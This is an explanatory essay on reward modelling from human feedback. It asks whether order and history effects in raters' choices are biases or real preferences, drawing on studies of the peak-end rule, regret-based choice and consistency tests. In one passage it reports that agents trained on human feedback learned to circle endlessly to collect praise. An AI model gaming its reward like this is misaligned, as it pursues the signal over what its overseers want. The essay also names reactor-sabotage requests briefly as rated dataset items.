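In the treasure example, the histories "been to the cupboard once" and "been to the cupboard twice" merge, because every later visit to the chest is worth the same after either. "Been to the cupboard" and "been only to the chest" stay separate, because a visit to the chest is worth 1 if the robot has been to the cupboard and 0 if it has been only to the chest. When the robot is in the hallway, exactly one bit is therefore enough to record whether it has been to the cupboard. Under the peak-end rule, the pain records 2-8-4 and 8-2-4 merge because both have a peak of 8 and a current level of 4.

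The third condition is there because differences can cancel out. Suppose one history makes a person enjoy rain more and sunshine less, by the same amount, and tomorrow's weather is a fair coin toss. Every plan for tomorrow may have the same average value as it would without that history. But the values differ once the weather is known, so merging the histories would lose something she cares about.

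Haskell proves that any other memory that reproduces the same evaluations must distinguish every pair of histories that this method distinguishes. The proof is for a consumer who plans over a fixed number of periods. It assumes, among other things, that her plans stay consistent over time and that more consumption now is better if her future is equally good. The robot and the pain records don't meet all these assumptions, so they only illustrate the merging rule.

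The memory can affect how someone evaluates a plan by changing what Haskell calls her beliefs or her tastes. Beliefs cover how she weighs an uncertain future, including both her expectations and her attitude to risk. For example, someone who has seen three wet days may expect a fourth. Tastes cover how much she enjoys something now and how she trades the present against the future. Someone used to excellent coffee, for instance, may enjoy ordinary coffee less.

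Haskell shows that the memory separates into a part for beliefs and a part for tastes under two further conditions. First, the same range of memories must be possible in every physical state, so that it makes sense to compare "the same memory" on a wet day and a dry one, though which memories count as the same is partly the modeller's choice. Second, any difference between two memories must affect the person's beliefs or tastes, so that the two parts together preserve all the information in the memory.

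A single memory can affect both what a person believes and how she feels. In Haskell's example of anxiety, a number rises after a disaster and falls in normal times. It is the person's estimate of the chance of another disaster, and it also makes her feel worse, so her choices may reflect pessimism or the unpleasantness of worrying. Similarly, a user who once lost a file might give high ratings to any assistant that asks before each deletion. She may be overestimating the danger, which is a factual mistake, or she may dislike worrying, in which case being asked is worth something to her even when the risk is tiny.

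### What counts as the state for a language model

Colaço Carr and colleagues describe a conversation as a decision problem in which the user's messages are the observations, the language model's messages are the actions, and each message may depend on everything before it. If the designer defines the state as the whole text so far, a state-based reward can depend on the order of any events within the conversation, such as an apology that comes before the wrong or a page-long reply that comes after a request for short ones.

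This depends on how much text the reward model receives. If it scores each reply without the earlier messages, the state is just that reply, and the user's request is as invisible as the key. If the designer cuts off the start of a long conversation to save space, any request made there is lost too.

Earlier sessions aren't part of the text. Suppose an assistant agreed on Monday to stop suggesting restaurants with meat, and on Thursday the user opens a new conversation and asks where to eat. Suggesting a steakhouse would seem reasonable to someone who read only Thursday's text, but the user would see it as a broken promise. A designer can fix this by adding notes from earlier sessions to the text, which is a form of state augmentation written in ordinary language.

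The text also doesn't show which answers the rater judged before this one, how long she has been working, or which side of the screen the answer was on. Bowling and colleagues' theory allows a reward to depend on what the designer observes rather than on what the agent observes, so a designer could add all of this to the reward model's input. The reward model could then represent fatigue, contrast and position effects.

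### Why fit is a poor test of bias

When no state-based reward matches a set of rankings, that alone isn't evidence of bias. In the treasure example, the rater made no mistake, and no reward fit her rankings because the state left out the key. If the designer treated her rankings as biased and smoothed them out, the robot would have no reason to fetch the key first. A mismatch could also come from things that aren't biases, such as pooling raters who differ in patience or including a rater who won't accept a certain risk however much they could gain.

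A good fit after state augmentation doesn't show that a preference is legitimate either, because a detailed enough state can accommodate almost any preference, much as in Broome's point about redescribing outcomes. Adding just the highest pain so far to the state is enough to reproduce the peak-end rule, including its reward for prolonging discomfort. Adding one bit for the side of the screen is enough to reproduce a preference for the left-hand answer. If the state included the previous tweet, a model could also learn the contrast effect in hate speech labels.

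Early and colleagues recognise this ambiguity in their own method. Their equation is the same whether its memory represents a feature of the world that the person can see but the state leaves out, her mood, her wishes about the order in which things happen, or a bias in how she sums up what she saw.

Abel and Ho's comparison with language helps explain why. They treat a reward function as notation that gets its meaning from the preferences it stands for. A richer state lets designers express more preferences, just as a larger vocabulary lets people say more things, both true and false.

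Still, knowing what a model needs to remember can help a designer decide what to ask about. If one bit accounts for a rater's rankings, the designer can ask her Dreier's question, whether she cares about what the bit records. This works whether the bit records the key or the side of the screen.

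## Why feedback alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

Suppose an AI travel assistant plans three-day holidays and learns from its customers' choices. One customer has tried two plans, and we somehow know how much she enjoyed each day. The last column averages her enjoyment of her best day and her last day, as in the peak-end rule.

| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Sum | Peak-end score |
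|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 9 |

She says she prefers plan B. On the *bias explanation*, a holiday is worth the sum of its days to her, but she misreports that value because she judges by the best day and the last. On the *preference explanation*, she values a holiday for its best day and its last, and she reports this accurately.

Her choices follow the peak-end scores under both explanations, so the Bradley-Terry rule gives plan B the same chance of being chosen, σ(9 − 6), or 95%. But the assistant should book plan A if the bias explanation is true and plan B if the preference explanation is true.

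More choices won't distinguish the two explanations, because both use the same score to predict what she'll choose. Suppose the assistant also offers plan C, which is plan B in reverse (9, 4, 2) and has a peak-end score of 5.5. Both explanations predict that she'll choose A over C 62% of the time and B over C 97% of the time. The predictions are also the same for every other pair of plans.

Her choices can still rule out other explanations. Perhaps she adds up the days but gives extra weight to very good ones. If each day counts as the cube of its score, plan A is worth 648 and plan B is worth 801, so she would prefer B even if order didn't matter to her. But plan C would also be worth 801. If she nearly always picks B over C, the assistant's designer can drop this explanation and conclude that order affects her choices, but still won't know whether she cares about order.

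### What behaviour can reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into what she does, mistakes included. For a rater, the planner is the response model. If π is her behaviour, then

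p(R) = π

The theorem assumes that an observer knows a person's policy π completely, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Even so, for every possible reward function R, some planner p produces π from R, because p can ignore R and produce π regardless. Perfect knowledge of her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. This includes reward functions that depend on order, because the state can include the whole history.

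Other ambiguities about rewards are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best. Watching a person in more environments can teach an observer more about her rewards if she always acts perfectly, but it doesn't necessarily help if she may be making systematic mistakes.

An AI system that knows nothing about R can't rely on caution to avoid large losses either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that whatever the system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. The travel assistant is in a better position because it has only two explanations to consider. If it can find a plan worth 4, 5 and 10, it should book that plan, which has a sum of 19 and a peak-end score of 10 and so beats both A and B on either explanation.

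### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They find that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. For the holiday customer, these would be:

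1. She wants nothing, and her planner makes these choices whatever the reward.
2. She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to make exactly the choices she makes.
3. She wants to avoid making those choices, and always does the worst thing by her own standards.

Any pair that fits her behaviour can generate that behaviour, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each absurd pair is that program with a few lines added, so favouring shorter pairs doesn't rule out the absurd ones, even if running time is taken into account as well as length.

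We can't tell a reward from its opposite by choosing the simpler explanation either. If a planner and a reward fit someone's behaviour, so does the same reward with a minus sign in front, paired with a planner that reverses the sign before acting. The two changes cancel out, and the program is barely longer. Measured by program length, "she wants good holidays and is fairly good at choosing them" is about as simple as "she wants bad holidays and is fairly bad at choosing them".

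The second absurd pair takes the preference explanation to an extreme by treating everything a person chooses as something she wanted. A rater's habit of picking the left-hand answer would then count as one of her values. Designers therefore can't rely on simplicity to keep biases out of the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones. They support this with informal arguments but haven't proved it. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to state its size in every situation and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so any particular account includes information that isn't in the behaviour.

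Critics have objected that this argument would also apply to physics, where a preference for simple theories has worked well. Physicists divide what they observe into the laws of nature and the conditions the universe started from, and absurd divisions are possible there too. One reply is that Occam's razor is insufficient in physics as well. Another is that someone who only wants predictions can use any division that predicts correctly, but the travel assistant has to separate the reward from the planner and act on the reward alone. A wrong division can lead the assistant to book the wrong holiday even if that division predicts every choice.

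The conjecture could be false. Perhaps the shortest program for a person's behaviour runs her real planner on her real reward. The absurd pairs would then be that program plus a few lines, so simplicity would favour the real pair. But the margin would be small, and it could depend on the programming language. The idea also assumes that something like a reward in people's heads drives what they do, which some people in the debate find very hard to believe.

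### In the rater's mind or in the world

The memory in Early and colleagues' reward model can represent something in the world or something in the rater's mind, and they call the choice "a matter of taste". The only restriction is that the memory can respond to events but can't cause them.

Suppose our customer's enjoyment of a walk drops by 2 points if it rained the day before. The path may still be muddy, or she may still be in a bad mood. If the assistant's records include the rain but neither the mud nor her mood, a reward model will learn the same memory in both cases, one that switches on after rain and takes 2 points off the next walk.

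The distinction matters once someone wants to remove a bias. Early and colleagues imagine a holiday-planning agent that learns from star ratings that customers judge a holiday by its peak and its end. The agent then spends more of the budget on those moments to get better ratings. In a footnote, they ask whether it should maximise the reward with the bias included or with the bias removed, in which case it would try to make every day equally good. They leave the question to people with more relevant expertise, but say that the reward model has to include the bias either way.

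A model that leaves out the bias may distort other rewards to fit the ratings. But including the bias doesn't show the designer which part of the model is the bias. If she replaces the peak-end score with a sum, the assistant will book plan A, which is correct only if the bias explanation is true. And if she removes the memory of rain because she thinks it represents a passing mood, the assistant may send people down muddy paths.

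### When the rater answers a different question

Both explanations of the holiday choice assume that the customer was telling the assistant which holiday was better. But an apparent order effect can also arise when raters answer a different question from the one the designer intended.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (reward). In the first two rounds, some trainers saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog that took a detour around them, and some saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the trainers judged the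 same first step.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average score for the same step in round three |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

This looks like a contrast effect, but the trainers may instead have been telling the dog whether it was improving. MacGlashan and colleagues model this kind of feedback with a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = value of taking this action now − value of carrying on as usual

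Suppose the shortest permitted route is worth 10, the detour 7 and the route through the green squares 2. The first step of the detour has an advantage of 7 − 2 = 5 for the bad dog, 7 − 7 = 0 for the alright dog and 7 − 10 = −3 for the good dog. A trainer who gave these scores would have stable values and make no errors.

The results only partly fit this model. It predicts a score of about zero for the alright dog, which was behaving as usual, but that dog got the lowest average of the three. The difference between the alright and good dogs wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment shows only that trainers were kinder to a dog that had been bad. Perhaps they rewarded progress and punished anything else short of the best route.

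If a designer treats these scores as rewards, the same step seems good for one dog and bad for another. Earlier research found that agents trained this way often learned to go round in circles to collect praise. MacGlashan and colleagues instead built an algorithm that treats each score as an estimate of the advantage, and used it to teach a real robot five behaviours. Their method keeps the effect of the learner's history on the feedback because that effect shows whether the learner is improving.

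Raters who compare clips may also be answering an unexpected question. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* contrasts two response models. The usual one assumes that people compare *partial return*, which is the sum of the rewards within each clip. The alternative assumes that they compare *regret*, which is how far the behaviour in each clip fell short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

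regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the best total reward still available from a given position. Suppose a delivery van is five squares from its destination and each move costs 1. In one clip it drives two squares towards the destination, and in the other it drives two squares away.

| Clip | V(start) | Rewards in the clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
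| Away | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

Because the partial returns are equal, the usual model predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the van that drives towards its destination. A designer who assumes that people judge by partial return could mistake their concern with what happens next for a bias towards endings.

Judging by regret can also look like a preference for improvement. A car that starts out heading for a crash and escapes with a scrape has low regret, while one that starts out safe and ends up speeding towards a wall has high regret. Raters who compare regret will prefer the first sequence, although it contains the only collision, even if they don't care whether a sequence improves or worsens.

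To see which model fits people better, the researchers collected 1,812 choices from 50 people who had learned the rewards as sums of money, such as $50 for a delivery and −$50 for hitting a sheep. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to choose the clip in which the van's position improved more (a correlation of about 0.3). The average prediction penalty was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. The regret model therefore predicts people's choices better, but much of what they chose remains unexplained.

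The paper proves that if people choose by regret, unlimited choices would reveal enough about the reward to find the best behaviour. If they choose by partial return, the choices don't always reveal enough. For example, changing the reward for every move from −1 to +1 raises the totals of equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same, even though the van would now do best by never arriving. The guarantee for regret doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because it takes the response model as given.

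Raters who think about what happens next also need to judge how capable the agent is, and what they have just watched can affect that judgment. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some people a video of a self-driving car driving safely and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving in 15 pairs of clips. People who had seen the crash chose caution more often (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video, and the analysis included only choices made with extreme confidence.

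A person who has just watched a crash may value speed and safety as much as anyone else, but doubt that this car can drive fast without hitting something. If so, the crash changed a belief, and the designer should ask whether that belief is accurate. Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of such beliefs in a simulation with an agent that moved at random half the time. The agent earned an average of −7.36 when the simulated rater expected that much randomness, and −8.45 when the rater expected none.

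Choosing the wrong response model isn't always disastrous. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) examine the case where people choose by regret but the designer assumes partial return. The reward model learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. The best action in every state scores 0 and the others score less, so an agent that maximises the total still behaves correctly. Errors in the learned scores can make the agent seek or avoid ending the task, but designers can prevent the worst failures by changing how they collect the clips. Although the designer misunderstands what the scores mean, both interpretations lead to nearly the same behaviour, whereas the two interpretations in the holiday example lead to different plans.

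### What could break the tie

People often agree about what someone else wants and whether that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions didn't come from observation. They call them *normative assumptions* and think a few modest ones might be enough for a system to learn the rest from data.

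The travel assistant's designer could decide whether the customer's extra weight on the last day is a bias or a preference by making one assumption. It counts as a bias if she assumes that a holiday is worth the sum of its days, and as a preference if she assumes that customers report their values faithfully. RLHF already uses both kinds of assumption, the first when it adds up the rewards in a clip and the second when it gives a whole answer a single score.

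Normative assumptions can also enter through routine data cleaning. In the delivery experiment, the researchers discarded the choices of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, reasoning that this person had misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention. This was reasonable because they had told everyone that hitting a sheep cost $50, but someone who understood the task and disliked sheep could have made the same choices.

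Another approach is to learn the response model from tasks where the reward is already known, then use it to infer the rewards for other tasks. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explains that an algorithm that learns the response model and the reward together, with no known rewards, can't tell a reward from its opposite.

For our customer, the known task could be to say which of two series of payments is worth more in total: $6, $6, $6 or $2, $4, $9. If she picks the second, she tends to add up badly, and the bias explanation of her holiday choice becomes more plausible. If she picks the first, she can add, which is some evidence that she meant what she said about the holidays. Neither answer is conclusive, because the designer has to assume that she judges holidays the way she judges payments. She might add up money correctly and still forget how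 much she enjoyed part of a holiday.

If no rewards are known, the same paper suggests starting with a planner that chooses perfectly, then adjusting the planner and the reward together to fit the behaviour. This rules out the absurd idea that people always do the opposite of what they want. But in the holiday case, whether the algorithm finds a bias would depend on what form the reward can take. If the reward can depend on the best day and the last day, the perfect planner already fits the customer's choices, so the algorithm doesn't need to add a bias. If the reward has to be a sum of fixed values for each day, the planner has to account for the effect of order, so the algorithm will find a bias.

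Evidence about how a person decides could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she'll probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the one better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same move. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, provided that the labels in the program meant what they seemed to mean, but nobody can yet read a human rater's brain in this way.

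The designer can ask the customer whether she meant to give the last day extra weight. Her answer would be useful evidence, but it would also be more feedback. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values, so even her answer could depend on what the designer asked first.

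## Tests for telling a bias from a legitimate preference

A designer who can't tell a bias from a preference by watching someone choose can still step in. She can swap the answers on the screen, ask again next week, explain something or offer a trade. She still needs assumptions, but each of these methods relies on a different one, and most are easier to defend than a blanket rule such as "people always mean what they choose". There are five main tests:

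1. *Invariance.* Change only the presentation, for instance by swapping two answers. If the choice follows the layout rather than the answer, the effect is a bias. This assumes that the tester knows what is mere presentation.
2. *Repetition.* Ask the same question again later. If the reply changes, the original label was weak evidence of a preference. This assumes that the person's values haven't changed in the meantime and that she isn't repeating her old reply from memory.
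3. *Endorsement.* Show the person how order affected her choice, and ask whether she stands by it. This assumes that she understands the effect and isn't just agreeing with the tester.
4. *Information.* Give her relevant facts that she lacked, and see whether the effect persists. This assumes that the facts are accurate and that the tester hasn't picked them to push her one way.
5. *Trading.* Offer her a series of swaps for small fees. If she accepts each one and ends up with what she had at the start, minus the fees, something is wrong with her preferences. This assumes that she judges each offer without regard to the trades before it.

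### Swapping the answers and asking again

Ghafouri and colleagues propose a version of the invariance test for RLHF. They define a rater's order consistency as the share of pairs on which she picks the same answer in both orders. They didn't run this test on either of their datasets, and their experiments cover only repeated ratings and changes of wording. The PARIKSHA evaluation did run a similar test, and the human choices in the two orders matched more than 90% of the time.

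Order consistency can mislead on its own, because a rater who answers at random will also change her choice when the answers swap places. Take a rater who chooses answer A 90% of the time when it is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right. If her choices are independent, two of them will come out as follows:

- the same answer both times: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%
- the left side both times: 0.9 × 0.4 = 36%
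- the right side both times: 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%

A rater who tossed a coin would pick the same answer in both orders 50% of the time, which isn't much lower than the observed rate. But she would pick the left side twice in 25% of pairs and the right side twice in another 25%, so the observed gap between 36% and 6% indicates a position effect.

It can also be hard to tell whether two versions differ only in presentation. Ghafouri and colleagues treat two requests for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor as the same request in different words. One is for steps to override the controls and ignore the alarms, and the other is for a plan to raise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater gave them harmfulness scores of 100 and 0, which is hard to defend. But on average raters scored the first request 15 points higher, and some of them may have seen a real difference. Swapping the positions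 of two answers on a screen avoids this problem because their content stays the same.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their judgments. Participants compared chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

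An agreement rate of 68% may sound poor, but people with fairly clear preferences would produce it. If someone picks her favoured answer 80% of the time, two independent choices match with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

People who have firm views on 36% of the pairs and guess on the rest would also produce 68% agreement, because 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. With weak preferences, every label carries some information, while with guessing most carry none. Telling the two explanations apart takes four judgements of each pair. Weak preferences would split the four evenly in 15% of pairs, and guessing would do so in 24%. Three judgements aren't enough, since both explanations predict that all three would match in 52% of pairs.

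Ghafouri and colleagues try to separate bias from legitimate preference by looking at what people were rating. The table breaks down their 44 cases in which identical content received inconsistent scores.

| Classification | Cases | Average difference in score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | An accurate explanation of geocaching rules, rated 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
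| Measurement artefact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

The average differences are similar in the three larger groups, so the size of a change is weak evidence of its cause. The researchers relied mainly on whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content as non-attitudes, but this doesn't confirm their categories, because they assigned the categories partly by the kind of content.

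Passing a repetition test doesn't establish that a preference is legitimate. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may make the same choices every time, while other raters are judging emotional support. A rater who always favors the right-hand answer will also repeat her choices as long as the layout stays the same.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined what happens when designers remove inconsistent raters. Using a dataset of harm ratings, they compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much random selections of that rater's scores varied. They then simulated panels of five raters, which decided by majority vote whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

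The 18.6% figure may be too high. According to the paper's appendix, 17 verdicts changed when the panels came from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they came from the less consistent half. If the dataset has about 150 prompts, 18.6% is the total for both halves, and filtering for consistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

The inconsistency measure can also count careful raters as inconsistent, because a rater who distinguishes mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will have varied scores, just like a careless rater. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the filter makes the dataset stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

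### Standing by a choice after seeing the conflict

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran an endorsement test of rules of rational choice with 110 participants, mostly students. The same method would work for order effects. For each rule, such as transitivity, participants decided whether to have a later choice made for them according to that rule. They then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had selected because people often break the rules on them. Participants whose choices broke a rule they had accepted saw the rule and the choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

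Participants accepted the rules about 85% of the time, but they broke accepted rules about as often as rejected ones. In the 468 conflicts between a choice and an accepted rule, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% of the time and changed nothing 37% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a changed choice as a sign that the original was a mistake by the person's own standards.

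Some participants may have gone along with whatever rule was on the screen. To check, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Participants accepted these opposite rules only about 10% of the time. When their choices conflicted with one of these rules, they changed the choices 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35% of the time.

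One of the rules is that someone who chooses A over B will do so every time the choice is repeated. When participants' choices conflicted with this rule, they changed their choices to fit it in 79% of 52 cases, and they never just dropped the rule. This suggests that people see their own unstable answers as something to correct.

The results are much weaker for independence, the condition that the mother with the coin breaks. Participants changed their choices in only 34% of these conflicts. In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 31% too. These changes are therefore weak evidence about whether people accept independence.

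Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule. They found robust evidence that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. Their own experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, though the effects were smaller. They found no such evidence for the rule about always choosing the same way, but the original data contain only seven conflicts between that rule and its opposite, so a real difference would have been hard to detect.

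Bayle and colleagues suspect that people may fail to recognise violations of complicated rules even when someone points them out. A person who leaves such a violation uncorrected may not have understood it, so leaving it doesn't show that she endorses her choice. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the existing methods as involving some kind of "education" or "preaching", and people may change their choices to please the teacher, even when the original choices reflected their real preferences.

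Reflection is less useful when people don't notice the effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The scenarios raised questions such as whether a harmful action is worse than a harmful failure to act. Order changed the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so the principles people use to justify a judgement can themselves be affected by order.

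In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to reduce the effect by making participants pause and encouraging them to consider different versions of the scenario. The order effects were no smaller, and philosophers were as susceptible as other academics. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that philosophers are subject to order effects.

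Nobody showed these philosophers the answers they would have given in the other order, so they didn't endorse the influence of order. But the studies do show that a judgement isn't legitimate just because a thoughtful expert still holds it after a pause.

### When people learn more

The information test suits effects that come from a gap in someone's knowledge. The cold-water choices look like a bias under this test, since people mostly avoided the extra pain once they could compare written records. Leniency late in a batch could be a bias or a legitimate preference. Suppose a rater sees all 50 tweets and then reviews her labels. If she relaxes her early labels to match her late ones, she had learned how bad tweets can get, and the lenient labels are the informed ones. If she makes her late labels stricter, she was probably tired when she gave them.

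An argument can also be relevant information. Bayle and colleagues cite experiments by Slovic and Tversky, and later ones by Humphrey and Kruse, in which people kept violating independence after reading arguments in favor of it. This is some evidence that they meant to violate it, though they may not have understood the arguments.

Whoever runs the test also has to choose what to tell people. A doctor could tell a patient that the longer colonoscopy contains more pain, or that patients remember it as less unpleasant. Both statements are true, and a patient who hears only one may decide differently from a patient who hears only the other, so a fair test would tell each patient both.

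### A sequence of trades

Preferences that depend on the order in which options are shown are easy to exploit. Suppose someone prefers whichever of two vouchers she sees second. A trader shows her the theatre voucher she already owns, then a cinema voucher, and she pays ten cents to swap. He then shows her the cinema voucher first and the theatre voucher second, and she pays ten cents to swap back, which leaves her with her original voucher and twenty cents less.

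A trader could seemingly do the same to anyone whose choices depend on the past. Suppose Nora prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Many people have both preferences. Together they violate independence, because the second choice is the first choice preceded by a 75% chance of getting nothing.

Nora has a ticket with a 25% chance of $3,000. A trader can exploit her in three steps:

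1. She pays $10 to exchange the ticket for a 20% chance of $4,000.
2. The trader runs the new lottery in two draws. Nora has a 25% chance of surviving the first draw, and if she does, an 80% chance of winning $4,000 in the second.
3. If she survives the first draw, she pays another $10 to exchange her 80% chance for $3,000 in cash.

Her overall chance of getting $3,000 is now 25%, the same as with her original ticket, but she has paid $10 or $20 in fees.

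The last step works only if Nora ignores the draw she has just survived, an assumption Machina rejected. If that draw still matters to her, she may value an 80% chance at the end of a longer gamble differently from an 80% chance offered on its own. She may then refuse the cash, leaving the trader with only the $10 she paid for a lottery she preferred.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a related solution he called resolute choice. A resolute person picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if she would choose differently starting from the middle. Nora might be tempted by the $3,000 and still refuse it, because she knows that people who give in end up paying and getting nothing in return. Her choice depends on history, since she would take the $3,000 if there had been no earlier draw, but the trader can't exploit her.

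Critics object that a resolute person acts against what she wants when she chooses, and ask why she should follow an old plan. A more cautious Nora could predict that she would give in later, and so refuse the first exchange. That would also protect her from the trader, but she would lose the lottery she preferred. So whether someone can be exploited depends on how she handles her plans as well as on what she prefers. The mother is safe for the same reason as Nora. She might pay a neighbour to toss a fair coin, but she wouldn't pay for a second toss.

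Some doubtful preferences also pass the trading test. A rater who always prefers the longer answer ranks answers consistently, so no series of trades she accepts can bring her back to the answer she started with, even if the long answers are bad. The peak-end rule is harder to classify. Someone who judges by it would pay to add minutes of milder pain to the end of an episode, and by her own scoring each purchase would leave her better off. We can call this exploitation only if we have already decided that the extra pain makes the episode worse.

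### Five cases compared

The table applies the tests to five order effects. "Found" marks results from the experiments described so far, and the other entries are predictions.

| Case | Invariance | Repetition | Endorsement | Information | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring the second-shown answer | Fails wherever the effect is real | Passes if the layout stays the same | Fails, since few people would defend it | Persists, because both answers are already in view | Fails |
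| Leniency late in a batch | Found to fail slightly, though the shuffling may have been faulty | Depends on where in the batch the tweet comes up again | Fails if she was tired, passes if she had learned | Shows whether she was tired or had learned | No obvious trade |
| Choosing the longer cold-water trial | Doesn't apply, because the trials differ | Probably passes, as a similar pattern with noise held over ten decisions | Uncertain, and may depend on when we ask | Found mostly to fail with written records | No circle, but she pays for more pain |
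| Preferring an improving wage | Doesn't apply, because the payments differ | Probably passes | Probably passes | Passes if she still wants it after seeing the lost interest | No circle, but she loses interest |
| The mother's coin | Doesn't apply, because the toss is a real event | Passes | Passes | Passes, since she knows all the facts | Passes if she keeps to the result |

The invariance test is decisive only for the order of presentation. In the last three cases, changing the order changes what happens to someone, so a different answer may be reasonable.

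The endorsement test can be awkward to run on position effects because a rater may not know that the layout influenced her, like the people who chose between identical stockings. It would be better to show her the pairs on which she changed her answer and let her revise either choice or say that she has no preference.

### When the tests disagree

A rater who consistently favors the second-shown answer can pass the repetition test but fail the invariance test. The designer should then go by the invariance test, because a consistent lean towards one side shows only that its cause is still present. The designer can decide this without asking anyone, since nobody has a reason to care which side of the screen an answer came from.

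The preference for a rising wage is different because the worker has a reason for it and gives up money to get it. Suppose she is paid once a year and could earn 5% interest on her salary. If she chooses a salary that rises by $1,000 a year from $23,000 to $27,000 over one that falls from $27,000 to $23,000, she gives up about $1,080 in interest over the five years. If she knows this and still wants the rising salary, it is worth that much to her, and the decision should be hers. If she changes her mind when she sees the figure, her original choice was a poor guide to what she wanted.

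People can also endorse both a general rule and a choice that breaks it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 83% of participants accepted independence as a general rule. The mother might accept it too if she saw it on a screen that showed lotteries as coloured circles, and then discover that her coin toss breaks it. She could give up the toss, or decide that a rule about lotteries shouldn't govern how she treats her children. The main strength of Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure is that it doesn't favour either response. A designer who let the general rule override her particular choice would be making that decision for her.

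The cold-water trials are the hardest case because the answer may depend on whether the tester asks before or after the experience. Someone who has been through both trials knows what they feel like but tends to misremember how cold the longer one was. For a medical procedure, it seems better to rely on the preference a patient states beforehand, once she knows how much pain each version involves and how she is likely to remember it. This isn't conclusive, because a description may not convey what it is like to live with a bad memory.

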